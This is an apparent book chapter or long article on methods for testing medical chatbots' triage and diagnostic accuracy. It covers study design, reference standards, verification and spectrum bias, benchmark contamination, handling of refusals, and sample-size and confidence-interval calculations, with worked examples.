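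*Addressing the need for economic modelling*, a set of recommendations for accuracy studies, also advises researchers to state the rule for combining results. A patient who acts on whichever opinion is more worrying follows an "or" rule, which can raise sensitivity but never specificity.

Korevaar and colleagues add a fourth role, a test used where none existed before. A chatbot would have this role for someone who would otherwise have asked nobody, and the right comparison is with what that person would have done alone.

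The same chatbot can play all of these roles on the same day, and good results in one role are weak evidence about another.

### The ideal trial in QUADAS-3

Systematic reviewers gather all the studies on a question and judge how far to trust each one. For studies of diagnostic accuracy, the usual tool is QUADAS, which Whiting, Tomlinson and colleagues (2026) revised in February as *QUADAS-3*. Their main addition is the "ideal test accuracy trial". Before judging any study, reviewers describe the trial that would answer their question properly, then look at how each real study differs from it. People planning a new study can compare their design with an ideal trial in the same way before they spend any money.

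The University of Bristol, which hosts the tool, lists six phases and how often reviewers carry out each.

| Phase | What reviewers do | How often |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | State the questions the review should answer | Once per review |
| 2 | Define the ideal test accuracy trial for each question | Once per review |
| 3 | Draw a flow diagram | Once per study |
| 4 | Choose which accuracy estimates to assess | Once per study |
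| 5 | Assess risk of bias and applicability | For each estimate |
| 6 | Make an overall judgement | For each estimate |

Phase 5 has four domains: participants, index test, target condition and analysis. For a chatbot, the participants domain covers which people or cases the researchers chose. The index test domain covers the chatbot's version, the prompts and whether the person scoring replies already knew the right answer. Reviewers of chatbot studies have extended the older QUADAS-2 to cover these details, as in *Large Language Models in Cardiology*. The target condition domain covers how the researchers defined the illness and established who had it. The analysis domain covers whom they included in the final count and how.

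Reviewers assess risk of bias in all four domains, but applicability only in the first three. Risk of bias is the chance that a study got the wrong answer to its own question. Applicability is whether its question matches the reviewers'. Suppose doctors type 200 well-documented stroke and non-stroke cases into a chatbot, and graders who don't know the diagnoses score the replies. The risk of bias may be low, but we learn little about how well the chatbot answers frightened people typing on their phones. A survey of real users on whether the chatbot was right covers the right people but has a high risk of bias, because their opinions are not an adequate reference standard.

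QUADAS-3 also changes what reviewers judge, from the whole study to each accuracy estimate in it. This matters when one study produces its estimates in different ways, as a Dutch study of telephone triage did. *Marburg Heart Score and INTERCHEST score for telephone triage* (Manten, Melessen and colleagues, 2026) followed adults who rang an out-of-hours service in Alkmaar about chest pain, and compared the national telephone protocol with two short checklists for heart disease. The protocol sorts callers into five urgency levels, and the researchers counted the top two, care within 60 minutes, as a positive result. The checklists had no established cut-off for telephone use, so the researchers tried several and chose the best balance of sensitivity and specificity in the same callers.

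A cut-off chosen that way tends to perform better in the study than it will in new callers. This problem affects the Marburg checklist's sensitivity of 88.9% but not the protocol's 97.2%, and a single grade for the whole study would hide that difference.

Both figures also come from only the 280 of 1,254 eligible callers whom the researchers could analyse. Of these, 81% had a high urgency rating, against 62% of the rest. The protocol missed only one of the 36 serious events among the callers analysed, whereas an earlier regional evaluation, which *Evaluation of the Marburg Heart Score and INTERCHEST score* cites, found that it underestimated the urgency of 27% of serious cases. Selection probably explains part of that difference.

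### Fitting a chatbot's replies to the method

To fill in the two-by-two table, researchers have to classify each reply as a flag or not a flag, but chatbots' replies seldom fall clearly into either category. With triage advice, researchers have to choose a point on the urgency scale and count every reply at or above it as a flag, and their choice can greatly change the result.

Sexton, Grimley and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and accuracy of digitally supported primary and secondary urgent care*, studied 98,946 calls to NHS 111, England's urgent-care telephone line. Call handlers without medical training assessed each caller first, and then a clinician, usually a nurse, rang back and assigned one of seven urgency levels. For 16,246 callers who then went to an emergency department, the study reports both the clinician's level and the urgency hospital staff assigned on arrival. The counts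 below use "very urgent or needing resuscitation on arrival" as the target condition.

| Clinician's advice that counts as a flag | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Care within 1 hour or sooner | 23% | 82% |
| Care within 2 hours or sooner | 55% | 53% |
| Care within 6 hours or sooner | 84% | 21% |

Every row describes the same clinicians and calls. Specificity would be higher among all callers, because the table leaves out those who stayed at home, most of whom were probably fine. The 84% sensitivity figure is incomplete without the six-hour threshold.

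Some researchers avoid the choice by reporting how often the chatbot's triage level matched the doctors'. In *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?*, a study of 39,375 patients in Greece, the best of seven models matched physicians 61.7% of the time. That figure doesn't show how many of the other 38% the model would have sent in too early and how many it would have told to wait.

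Sometimes a chatbot gives no usable advice because it refuses to answer or keeps asking questions until the user gives up. Fierenz, Akacha and colleagues (2025), in *The Estimand Framework in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, call such incidents "interfering events" and recommend that researchers decide beforehand how to treat each kind. Suppose that in 100 emergencies a chatbot flags 70, reassures 10 and gives no usable answer in 20. Dropping the 20 gives a sensitivity of 87.5%. Counting them as wrong gives 70%, and counting them as warnings, assuming a refusal sends people to a doctor, gives 90%. Fierenz and colleagues note that most diagnostic studies drop missing or inconclusive results, which can inflate both sensitivity and specificity.

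Diagnosis raises a different difficulty because chatbots tend to offer a list of possible conditions. Researchers usually report "top-k accuracy", the share of cases in which the correct condition is among the first *k* suggestions. *Comparative analysis of large language models in clinical diagnosis* uses *k* = 1, 5 and 10. In *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), OpenAI's o1-preview put the correct diagnosis first in 52% of difficult published cases and somewhere on its list in 78.3%.

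Top-k accuracy resembles sensitivity but differs from it, and it doesn't measure false alarms. Every case has a correct diagnosis to find, so the calculation includes no people without the condition. Wrong suggestions don't count against the score, so a longer list can raise it but never lower it. In the ten-item lists that Hirosawa and colleagues analysed, physicians had marked 823 diagnoses correct and 10,875 incorrect, about 13 wrong for every right one.

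To measure sensitivity and specificity, researchers have to pick one condition and include people who don't have it. Suppose 1,000 people have chest pain and 50 of them have a clot in the lung. A chatbot lists a clot among its first five suggestions for 45 of the 50, and also for 665 of the other 950. Its top-5 accuracy for people with clots is 90%, but a person for whom it lists a clot has only a 6.3% chance of having one, up from 5% for the whole group. If it puts a clot first for only 20 of the 50 and for 19 of the others, its top-1 accuracy is 40%, but it is right about half the time when it puts a clot first.

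Including healthy people can also show whether a model is more likely to miss disease or to diagnose it in people who are well. *SUP-MIMIC* (2026), a benchmark that includes them, found that nearly all the models tested were much better at recognising healthy cases than diseased ones.

For treatment advice, researchers have to rate the replies for harm or follow what happens to patients. In *Dr. GPT Will See You Now, but Should It?* (2025), raters judged 80.8% of the answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o to everyday health questions not harmful. That figure is not a sensitivity, and the other 19.2% of answers would not necessarily have hurt anyone. The raters judged only the text, and harm depends on whether users follow the advice and what they would have done otherwise. Ratings mean more when the same raters also score answers from a pharmacist or nurse, without knowing who wrote each answer. Only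 a trial that randomly assigns people to different sources of advice can show whether the chatbot's users end up healthier.

### An ideal trial for chest pain

The rewritten claim has a chatbot replacing a telephone line, and its ideal trial could look like this.

| Element | Specification |
|---|---|
| Participants | Every adult, from a large group who signed up while well, who gets new chest pain at home and wants advice |
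| Information | Whatever they choose to type or say, including answers to follow-up questions |
| Index test | One named chatbot version with its default settings, unchanged throughout |
| Comparison | The public telephone advice line |
| Order | Everyone uses both, in random order, and acts on the more urgent advice |
| Flag | Advice to call an ambulance or get care within 60 minutes |
| No usable advice | Counts as no flag, for an unanswered call as much as for a chatbot's refusal |
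| Target condition | An illness present at the time of asking that causes death or needs urgent hospital treatment |
| Reference standard | The same heart tests for everyone that day, six weeks of medical records, and a panel of doctors who don't know what advice anyone received |
| Analysis | Everyone enrolled stays in the count, and no threshold changes after the results are in |

The trial doesn't cover people who call an ambulance straight away, because they don't ask anyone for advice. Signing participants up beforehand brings in people who would never have called the line, whom a study like Manten's can't include.

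Using both services protects people from a bad answer by either one, but someone who has just answered a chatbot's questions may give the nurse a better account of the pain. The main comparison should therefore use only the service each person reached first, which is a fair comparison because the order is random.

Giving everyone the same tests prevents verification bias. Manten and colleagues had no standard set of tests and relied on follow-up after at least six weeks. Nearly 80% of the serious events were found on the day of the call, so the long follow-up is needed to find the rest. The panel has to decide whether each late illness was already present when the person asked, because no adviser could have caught an illness that began three weeks later.

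The trial also needs a rule for success, written before the first participant enrols. One possible rule is that the chatbot's sensitivity must be no more than two percentage points below the telephone line's, and its specificity must be at least as high. The two-point margin reflects a judgement about how many extra missed illnesses people would accept in exchange for an answer at any hour without waiting on hold, and patients should help make that judgement.

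## Choosing the cases and settling the right answers

Most researchers collect or write their cases in advance, because few can follow a large group of healthy people until enough of them get chest pain. They decide on the right answer to each case and then put the cases to the chatbot. Mistakes in choosing the cases or deciding on the answers can make a chatbot look much better or worse than it is.

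### Where test cases come from

| Source | Where the right answer comes from | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Medical exam questions | The examiners' answer key | Irrelevant or missing facts, and most people with nothing wrong |
| Published puzzle cases | Usually a laboratory or tissue diagnosis | Common illnesses and healthy people |
| Written vignettes | The writer's intention, or a panel of doctors | The patient's own words, and anything the writer didn't think of |
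| Past medical records | What doctors found later | People who never sought care, and what the patient would have typed |
| Consecutive real patients | Tests, follow-up or a panel | People who ask nobody, and rare illnesses unless the group is very large |

Exam questions are easy to obtain, and models now do very well on them. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) tested 14 models on 3,076 questions from four public sets, though it didn't include the leading general-purpose models from Anthropic or Google. The best model scored 94.7% on questions from the US medical licensing exam, compared with 87% for human experts. The researchers then hid the answer options where that made sense and asked 12 of the models to answer in their own words. Average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. The two models that Google had adapted for medicine had the largest drops, of 40.0 and 37.6 percentage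 points.

Some of that fall may come from marking good answers wrong, because a question written with four options can have several good answers once the options are removed. Open questions are still closer to real use, since people asking about a rash don't supply a list of possible answers.

Doctors publish puzzle cases because the cases are unusual or hard, and each one has a diagnosis to find. A chatbot that readily suggests rare diseases can do well on them and still frighten many people who have ordinary headaches.

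People who write vignettes know the right answer and tend to hint at it in the text. *AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, 2026) combines cases from five public collections into a benchmark, a fixed set of test cases with answers, for testing advice on urgency. One collection contained 45 vignettes that researchers wrote years ago to test online symptom checkers. Thirteen used phrases that hint at how urgent the case is, such as "presents to the emergency room", so the *AcuityBench* team replaced those phrases with neutral ones.

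The team also left out 68 conversations because they gave a doctor too little information to judge. In one, the user wrote only that an infant had been crying for two hours. Leaving these out makes sense when every case needs a label, but worried parents do send messages like that, and the best reply is to ask for more information.

Past records describe real patients, but clinicians wrote them after asking questions, taking measurements and often ordering tests, so the records include facts that a person at home doesn't have. Records also cover only people who sought care. All 39,375 patients in the Greek triage study had already reached an emergency department, so the study can't show how a model would advise people wondering whether to go.

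The safest way to choose cases is to include everyone who asks for advice during a set period, even if their cases are dull or difficult. Most published studies of medical chatbots don't do this, partly because emergencies are rare. If 2% of users have an emergency, testers need 10,000 users to find 200 emergencies.

Testers can score 600 replies instead of 10,000 if they define the group of 10,000 people, keep all 200 emergencies, and add a random 400 of the other 9,800 people. Each of those 400 then counts as 24.5 people in the two-by-two table. In *Advantages of the nested case-control design in diagnostic research*, samples drawn this way from patients with a suspected clot in a deep vein gave, on average, nearly the same accuracy as the full group. The method works because the emergencies and the other cases come from the same group of people. Testers still have to find out which 200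 had an emergency.

### Easy cases and hard ones

Suppose a chatbot catches 95% of textbook emergencies and 50% of those with vaguer symptoms. If 90% of the emergencies in a test are textbook cases, its sensitivity is 90.5%. If only 40% of real users' emergencies are textbook cases, its sensitivity in use is 68%. This change in measured accuracy due to the mix of cases is called a spectrum effect. Specificity likewise depends on the mix of non-emergencies, since false alarms are easier to avoid with a question about vitamins than with heartburn, which can feel like a heart attack.

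The mix is most flattering when testers compare people who are plainly ill with people who are plainly well. Lijmer, Mol and colleagues (1999), in *Empirical Evidence of Design-Related Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Tests*, examined 184 studies of 218 tests to see how far design flaws change the results. They compared the studies on the diagnostic odds ratio, which combines sensitivity and specificity in one number. In the letters of the two-by-two table it is

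diagnostic odds ratio = (*a* × *d*) / (*b* × *c*)

or the positive likelihood ratio divided by the negative one. In studies that recruited sick people and a separate group of controls, the ratio was about three times as high as in studies of ordinary patients under investigation. That is a smaller change than it sounds. A test with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity has a diagnostic odds ratio of 16, and one with 87.4% for both has a ratio of about 48. So a test that is wrong about one person in five would look as if it were wrong about one in eight.

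The threefold figure is an average, and some reviews find no inflation. *Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis* reviewed a genetic test for the disease. Leaving out four studies whose controls had never been suspected of having it made little difference to the pooled result, and the remaining five had a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99%. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Medical Imaging–Based Artificial Intelligence for Osteonecrosis*, a review of software that looks for dying bone in hip scans, found the reverse of inflation. Eight studies with healthy controls had a pooled sensitivity of 89% and specificity of 93%, while four whose controls had other diseases reached 95% and 96%. Both reviews are small, and the studies tested different software on different scans, which could hide an effect of the controls.

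AcuityBench offers a more direct comparison for chatbots, because the same 12 models answered cases from all five collections. On cases with one clear answer, the models chose the right level of urgency 79.4% of the time for HealthBench, OpenAI's set of test conversations about health, but only 61.1% of the time for patients' Reddit posts. Three-quarters of the clear HealthBench cases were emergencies, which the models classified most accurately.

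The change of cases also lowered some models' scores far more than others'. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 89.1% on HealthBench and 85.1% on Reddit, while Meta's Llama 3.3 70B fell from 68.0% to 37.2%. When Linzmayer and colleagues gave the four levels of urgency equal weight, every model's overall accuracy dropped, though the models' ranking stayed broadly the same. If a study reports results separately for each kind of case, readers can calculate overall accuracy for the mix they expect.

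### Cases the model has already seen

A language model's training data may include the test cases and their answers, which would let the model repeat an answer without working it out. Researchers call this contamination, and they can seldom check for it directly because most developers don't publish their training data.

One indirect way to check whether a model has memorised a benchmark's texts is to see if it can complete them. *MedFact* (2025), a Chinese benchmark for medical fact-checking, gave models the first half of each text and asked them to write the rest. The continuations shared almost no wording with the real endings, which is good evidence that the models hadn't memorised the texts, though they could still have learned the facts in them.

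Nananukul and Kejriwal devised a harder check for exam questions, in which each model saw only the answer options and had to write the question. A separate model judged whether the result matched the original. The strongest models rebuilt about a quarter of the questions, and the weakest rebuilt 9.3%. Models were more accurate on the questions they could rebuild, by 7.4 points on average when the options were shown and 14.5 points when they were not.

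That suggests memory, but a good model can also guess a question from distinctive options, and an easy question may be easier both to guess and to answer. Stronger evidence comes from the questions that models answered correctly but couldn't rebuild. These were the largest group for every model, between 56% and 71% of the total, so memory of the questions probably doesn't explain most of the scores. This isn't proof, because a model may have seen a question and still be unable to rebuild it.

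Any check for whether a model has already seen the test cases needs a control, a model that can't have seen them. *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks* (2026) tried four popular detection methods on models that answer questions about medical images. On one benchmark, several medically trained models showed apparent signs of contamination, but so did an older general model that had almost certainly never seen the questions. Two of the four methods were unreliable on their own.

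Testers can avoid most of the problem by using cases newer than the model. For *LiveMedBench*, Yan, Ji and colleagues (2026) collect new cases every week from online communities where verified doctors answer questions. Of 38 models, 32 scored lower on cases that appeared after their training data ended than on the full set, by at most 3.99 points. The full set includes the new cases, so the gap between old and new cases is somewhat larger.

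Yan and colleagues attribute the drop to contamination and outdated medical knowledge. Their follow-up suggests that outdated knowledge matters. On cases from January 2026, letting the models look up medical literature raised all six scores that the team compared. GLM-4.5, for example, rose from 16.2% to 20.5%, against 22.5% on the full set. Access to literature makes up for missing knowledge, but it wouldn't restore the advantage of having memorised a case. The newer cases may also have been harder.

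Using cases published after a chatbot's training cutoff doesn't help if the chatbot can search the web, because it may find the case and the doctor's reply. The safest cases are ones that have never been online, such as those in hospital or veterinary records that testers have permission to use and keep private afterwards. New answers to old cases also help a little. AcuityBench uses public cases, so the models may have seen many of them, but they can't have memorised the urgency levels that doctors assigned for the benchmark.

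### Checking the people the chatbot reassured

After choosing good cases, testers still have to establish the right answer for each one, and often they do so only for some. If a warning from the chatbot leads to tests but reassurance usually doesn't, even a careful study can have the same verification bias that inflates testimonials.

Suppose 1,000 people ask a chatbot about their symptoms. It rates 200 of the cases urgent, and doctors check all 200. Doctors check only 80 of the 800 people it reassures.

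| | Truly urgent | Not urgent | Never checked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot says urgent | 90 | 110 | 0 | 200 |
| Chatbot says not urgent | 2 | 78 | 720 | 800 |

Dropping the 720 unchecked people overstates the chatbot's sensitivity, at 90 / 92 = 97.8%, and understates its specificity, at 78 / 188 = 41.5%. The chatbot seems to miss fewer sick people and raise more false alarms than it does, because the doctors checked everyone it warned but only a tenth of those it reassured.

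The usual correction, named after Begg and Greenes, assumes that the unchecked people resemble the checked people who got the same answer. Two of the 80 checked people (2.5%) were truly urgent, so the estimate for all 800 is 20.

| | Truly urgent | Not urgent |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot says urgent | 90 | 110 |
| Chatbot says not urgent | 20 | 780 |

The corrected sensitivity is 90 / 110 = 81.8%, and the corrected specificity is 780 / 890 = 87.6%. The same calculation for sensitivity as a formula is

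sensitivity = *f* × *p* / (*f* × *p* + (1 − *f*) × *m*)

where *f* is the share of people the chatbot flags (0.2), *p* the share of flagged people who are truly urgent (0.45), and *m* the share of reassured people who are truly urgent, estimated from those checked (0.025).

The predictive values are the same in both tables because each is calculated only among people who got the same answer. A flag is right 45% of the time and a reassurance 97.5% of the time. The diagnostic odds ratio is 31.9 both before and after the correction, so a reader who looked only at that number would miss the problem. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes this as a general weakness of the ratio, which can fail to reveal biases that push sensitivity and specificity in opposite directions.

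The correction assumes that whether doctors check someone depends only on the chatbot's answer. If doctors instead checked the 80 people because their condition got worse, and none of the other 720 was urgent, the chatbot missed only 2 people and its sensitivity really is 97.8%. If doctors checked the 80 who answered the phone, and 5% of the rest were urgent, some of them too ill to pick up, the chatbot missed 38 people and its sensitivity is 70.3%. Specificity stays between 87% and 88% in both cases.

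De Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues (2011), in *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*, point out that this assumption can't be tested from the data, since nobody knows the truth about the unchecked people. They favour methods that use everything known about each patient, such as age and other symptoms, to estimate the missing results. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* describes a related extension for studies where whether someone gets checked depends on several tests, which would suit a study where some people ask both a chatbot and a nurse. A simpler solution is to pick the 80 at random and make sure all of them get checked, which makes the assumption true by design.

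Even checking a random 80 of the people the chatbot reassured leaves its sensitivity uncertain, because the corrected figure depends on only 2 urgent cases. The true rate of urgent cases among reassured people could plausibly be between 0.3% and 8.7%, which gives a sensitivity from 97% down to 56%. A simulation study, *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, found that the corrections fail when checks turn up few missed cases. Testers should therefore do much of their checking on people the chatbot reassured, although they will find the fewest illnesses there.

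The bias can be large. In *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure*, which concerns a needle test for breast cancer, correcting for it lowered the estimated sensitivity from 97% to 86%. The bias was also common, at least in older work. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found it in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals.

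### Biopsies, follow-up and panels

Laboratory and tissue diagnoses are the most convincing reference standards, but they work only when there is something to sample. A surgeon can't biopsy a patient who has no lump. These tests can also be too sensitive. De Groot and colleagues give the example of appendicitis, where a pathologist can find a few inflamed cells in an appendix that would have healed by itself. Doctors who instead followed the same patient for some weeks would count them as healthy. Someone deciding whether to go to hospital mostly wants to know whether they will recover without treatment, which favours follow-up, but doctors could not ethically withhold surgery from everyone to find out.

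Researchers often compromise by giving people who test positive the better check and everyone else a simpler one. A study of a simple elbow test for fractures planned X-rays for patients who couldn't straighten the arm and a phone call after 7 to 10 days for those who could. Its analysis combined the results as if the two checks were equivalent. But 181 patients who could straighten the arm had X-rays anyway. When de Groot and colleagues used those patients' results to estimate what X-rays would have shown in everyone, the probability that a patient who could straighten the arm had no fracture fell below the 97% that doctors wanted.

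A chatbot study could easily do the same. People the chatbot sends to hospital might get a scan, which may find a tiny blood clot, while people it reassures might get a phone call, and the study would record them as healthy even if they had a tiny clot that dissolved unnoticed. De Groot and colleagues advise researchers to report accuracy separately for each reference standard, here the scan and the phone call.

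Researchers usually ask a panel of doctors to settle how soon a person should have sought care, and they must choose what information to give the panel. In AcuityBench, doctors judged each case only from the information in it. In the chest pain trial, the panel would also see six weeks of medical records.

A panel that sees only what the chatbot was told can disagree with a panel that also sees the patient's later records. For mild pain after a heavy meal, the first might reasonably suggest an appointment the next day, while the second can see that the patient had a heart attack. Testers who use the first panel's answers measure whether a chatbot does as well as a doctor with the same information. Those who use the second panel's answers measure how often it catches serious illness, including illness that no adviser could have recognised. A study should state which kind of panel it used,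 because a chatbot could do well by one standard and badly by the other.

### Keeping the chatbot's answer from the panel

Panel members shouldn't know the chatbot's answer when they settle the right one. If a chatbot and an independent panel agree on 70 of 100 cases, a panel that sees the chatbot's answers first and gives way in a third of the 30 disputes will agree on 80. The chatbot will then appear 10 points more accurate, although its answers are the same. Likewise, anyone who interprets an unclear reply from the chatbot shouldn't know the right answer.

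Incorporation bias occurs when a test's result helps decide the correct answer it is scored against. *Early-Onset Neonatal Sepsis* reviewed 18 studies of a blood test for serious infection in newborns. In 10 of them, an older blood test used for comparison was also part of the definition of infection, which gave it an unfair advantage. Only 2 of the 18 reported whether the people reading one result knew the other.

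Chatbot studies have a new version of this problem, because researchers increasingly use language models to build the answer key. In LiveMedBench, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b checked doctors' advice against medical literature, and the team discarded any case where the model flagged a conflict. The same model was one of the 38 being tested. If it misread the evidence in some cases, those cases could have been removed before it had to answer them. Two physicians reviewed 50 of the remaining cases and approved nearly all the advice, but their review can't show whether any cases were wrongly discarded.

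### What a flawed answer key does to the score

Even a blinded panel makes mistakes, and testers may then mark a chatbot's correct answer wrong. Suppose 100 of 1,000 people truly need urgent care. A panel recognises 90 of them and wrongly calls 45 of the other 900 urgent, so its answer key lists 135 urgent cases. The table shows how three chatbots would score against that key.

| Chatbot | True sensitivity | True specificity | Measured sensitivity | Measured specificity |
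|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 100% | 100% | 66.7% | 98.8% |
| Wrong 10% of the time, independently of the panel | 90% | 90% | 63.3% | 89.1% |
| Makes the panel's mistakes | 90% | 95% | 100% | 100% |

The panel labelled 135 cases urgent, but 45 of them weren't. A chatbot that judged every case correctly would therefore appear to miss a third of the urgent cases, while one that copied the panel's mistakes would get a perfect score. Because most cases aren't urgent, even a low rate of false alarms by the panel puts many wrongly labelled cases in the answer key.

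Adding doctors to the panel can reduce mistakes. If each of three doctors independently missed 10% of urgent cases, a majority vote would miss 2.8%. But doctors who trained in the same way tend to miss the same cases, so the real gain is probably smaller.

Comparisons between two advisers are usually less distorted, because both are marked against the same faulty answer key. In simulations, *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* found strong bias in the difference between two tests' sensitivity or specificity only when one test tended to make the same errors as the reference standard and the other didn't. That could easily happen when a chatbot is compared with a telephone nurse. If the panel and the nurse follow the same guidelines, they may make the same mistakes, and the nurse will seem more accurate than she is. A chatbot trained on those guidelines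 could get the same advantage.

### Cases on which doctors disagree

A panel's vote can hide how much the doctors disagreed, but AcuityBench keeps that information. Five of its twenty emergency physicians rated each case without seeing one another's answers. They chose between staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, and going to an emergency department now. A doctor who thought two neighbouring levels equally reasonable could choose both. The ChatGPT Health study similarly accepted a range of answers for some cases.

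The middle of the five ratings normally became the label. To measure disagreement, Linzmayer and colleagues numbered the levels from 1 to 4, squared the gap between each pair of doctors' ratings, and averaged the results. They counted the gap as zero if one doctor's range overlapped the other's rating. Cases with an average above 0.75 went into a separate "ambiguous" group.

Suppose three of five emergency physicians choose "within 24 to 48 hours" and two choose "emergency department now". Six of the ten pairs differ by one level, so the average is 0.6 and the case counts as agreed, with the less urgent label. A chatbot that sends this person to the emergency department is marked wrong, though two of the five physicians gave the same answer. If four physicians choose "within weeks" and one chooses "emergency department now", four pairs differ by two levels, the average is 1.6, and the case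 is ambiguous. Under this rule, one physician far from the rest counts as more disagreement than an almost even split between neighbouring levels.

The benchmark contains 914 cases. The physicians rated 667 of them, and the other 247 kept the labels from their original collections. Of the rated cases, 217 were ambiguous. On a standard scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, the physicians' agreement was 0.041 on these cases and 0.863 on the rest. The ambiguous cases included 133 of the 362 Reddit posts. Dropping the disputed cases would therefore remove more than a third of the posts that real patients wrote and leave an easier test.

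Accuracy varied widely among the 12 models on the 527 cases with a single clear label. When asked to pick one of the four urgency levels, Llama 3.3 70B was right 53.3% of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 was right 85.3% of the time. When the models replied in ordinary conversation instead, and another model judged how urgent each reply sounded, every model over-triaged less and under-triaged more. Claude Opus 4.7's under-triage rate rose from 7% to about 25%. A common fault in emergencies was suggesting a call to a doctor first and mentioning the emergency department only later in the reply.

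The team asked each model about the 217 ambiguous cases five times and compared the spread of its answers with the doctors'. No model came close to matching the doctors' spread, and most were much more consistent. This is partly expected, because one doctor asked five times would probably also be more consistent than five doctors. But the difference remained when the team combined the answers of three leading models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. More than half of the pooled answers fell on a single level in 91.2% of cases, while the doctors agreed about as strongly in only 8.3%. The pooled answers also leaned towards more urgent care, by about a third of a level on average.

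The team then showed one of the models, GPT-5.4, all the doctors' ratings and asked it to settle each dispute and explain why the doctors disagreed. An emergency physician from outside the panel reviewed 20 of the most divided cases. The physician agreed with GPT-5.4's level of urgency in 10 and with the panel's middle rating in only 6, but rated the model's explanation at least 4 out of 5 every time.

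Missing facts caused many of the disputes. In one case, someone had pupils of different sizes after a blow to the head, and the right advice depended on whether the difference was new. The physician chose the emergency department and GPT-5.4 chose staying at home. In another, a person had walked through a doorway near a bat, and the advice depended on whether it could have touched her. The physician chose staying at home and GPT-5.4 chose the emergency department.

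All 20 raters on the panel were emergency physicians, 17 of them in city hospitals. Family doctors might rate urgency differently, especially for milder complaints. The benchmark also required a single level of urgency for the person with unequal pupils, although a chatbot could have asked them whether their pupils had always been that way.

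## Deciding how many cases are needed and how to weigh errors

Before questioning a chatbot, testers should decide which measure matters most, what error rate they will accept, how many cases they need, and how to count refusals and unclear replies. Testers who make these choices after seeing the replies can usually find a combination that looks good. With three possible cut-offs for "urgent" and three ways to treat refusals, they could calculate nine sensitivities from the same replies and publish the highest.

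### Writing the plan down first

Preregistration means filing the plan in a dated public registry before collecting any data, so that readers can compare the published analysis with the planned one. The randomised trial of 1,298 people was preregistered, but studies of diagnostic tests rarely are. *Has the STARD statement improved the quality of reporting* examined 114 accuracy studies published in the journal *European Radiology* in 2015 and 2019. Only one gave a registration number, and fewer than a fifth explained the number of cases or the handling of unclear results. Sounderajah, Guni, Liu and colleagues (2025) extended the STARD checklist to AI in *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*. The extended checklist covers registration, the number of cases and the handling of unclear results, as well as a clear distinction between cut-offs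 chosen in advance and those chosen while exploring the data.

For advice on urgency, the main measure should usually be sensitivity for emergencies, with a minimum specificity, because a chatbot that sends everyone to hospital has perfect sensitivity. The plan also has to define a miss. The review *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* (2026) found under-triage rates from 2% to 17.2%, and the lowest rate may partly reflect a stricter definition that was limited to harm.

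Korevaar and colleagues describe several ways to set the acceptable error rate. Researchers can ask clinicians. When one team did this, 67 of 84 paediatricians said they would accept missing no more than 5% of streptococcal throat infections. Researchers can also use a rate that doctors already accept. For example, doctors who rule out a clot in the lung without a scan commonly accept up to a 3% risk of a clot in the next three months, because that is the risk after a negative result on an older, more invasive test.

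A test also needs a rule for counting refusals and other unclear replies. Under the "intention to diagnose" rule, which *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* recommends, an unclear reply counts as a miss if the person is ill and as a false alarm if the person is well. Soccio, Di Napoli and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Meet Gynecologic Ultrasound*, used this rule when they asked GPT-5 whether 300 growths near the ovaries were benign or malignant, based on written descriptions of ultrasound scans. With one prompt, GPT-5 gave no clear answer for 27 growths and was right about 220, an accuracy of 73.3%. With a second prompt, which added a blood test result, it gave no clear answer for 13 and was right about 224, or 74.7%. Dropping the unclear replies would raise the figures to 80.6% and 78.0% and put the first prompt ahead, though both gaps are small enough to be chance.

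The chest pain trial described earlier counts a refusal as no flag, which is more lenient than intention to diagnose. A chatbot that refused to answer anyone would have a specificity of 100% under the trial's rule and 0% under intention to diagnose. The trial's rule is closer to what happens to a healthy person who gets no answer and stays at home. Also reporting the unclear replies separately lets readers apply either rule.

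### Confidence intervals and the rule of three

A sample of cases gives only an estimate of a chatbot's accuracy. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95 of every 100 studies. For a proportion *s* measured on *n* independent cases, the usual approximation is

*s* ± 1.96 × √(*s*(1 − *s*) / *n*)

The square root is called the standard error. In the earlier example of 1,000 people, the chatbot's specificity of 80% is based on 980 people, and its interval runs from 77.5% to 82.5%. Its sensitivity is based on only 20 emergencies, of which it caught 18, and the formula gives an impossible upper limit above 100%. The Clopper–Pearson method, which Soccio and colleagues used, works for small numbers and gives an interval from 68% to 99%. A test on 1,000 people can therefore measure specificity precisely but give only a rough estimate of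 sensitivity.

Korevaar and colleagues recommend that the whole confidence interval, not just the estimate, lie above the minimum. They describe a study of rules that use symptoms to decide which children with a sore throat have a streptococcal infection and need antibiotics. About 35 in 100 of these children have the infection, so a rule with 85% sensitivity would lead to about 30 correct prescriptions. The researchers wanted at most 40 prescriptions per 100 children, so at most 10 of the 65 uninfected children could receive one, which requires a specificity of about 85%. One rule's estimates exceeded both minimums, but its intervals extended below them, and the researchers judged it insufficient.

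That study's sample size was not calculated in advance. Korevaar and colleagues calculate that testing a rule with a true sensitivity of 92% and specificity of 95% would require 179 children with the infection and 76 without. To find 179 infected children, researchers would have to enrol at least 511 children with sore throats.

When a chatbot misses nothing, the rule of three gives a quick upper limit. If it misses none of *n* emergencies, the upper 95% limit on its miss rate is about 3/*n*. The rule comes from finding the miss rate *r* at which a perfect run would happen only one time in 20:

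(1 − *r*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *r* ≈ 3/*n*

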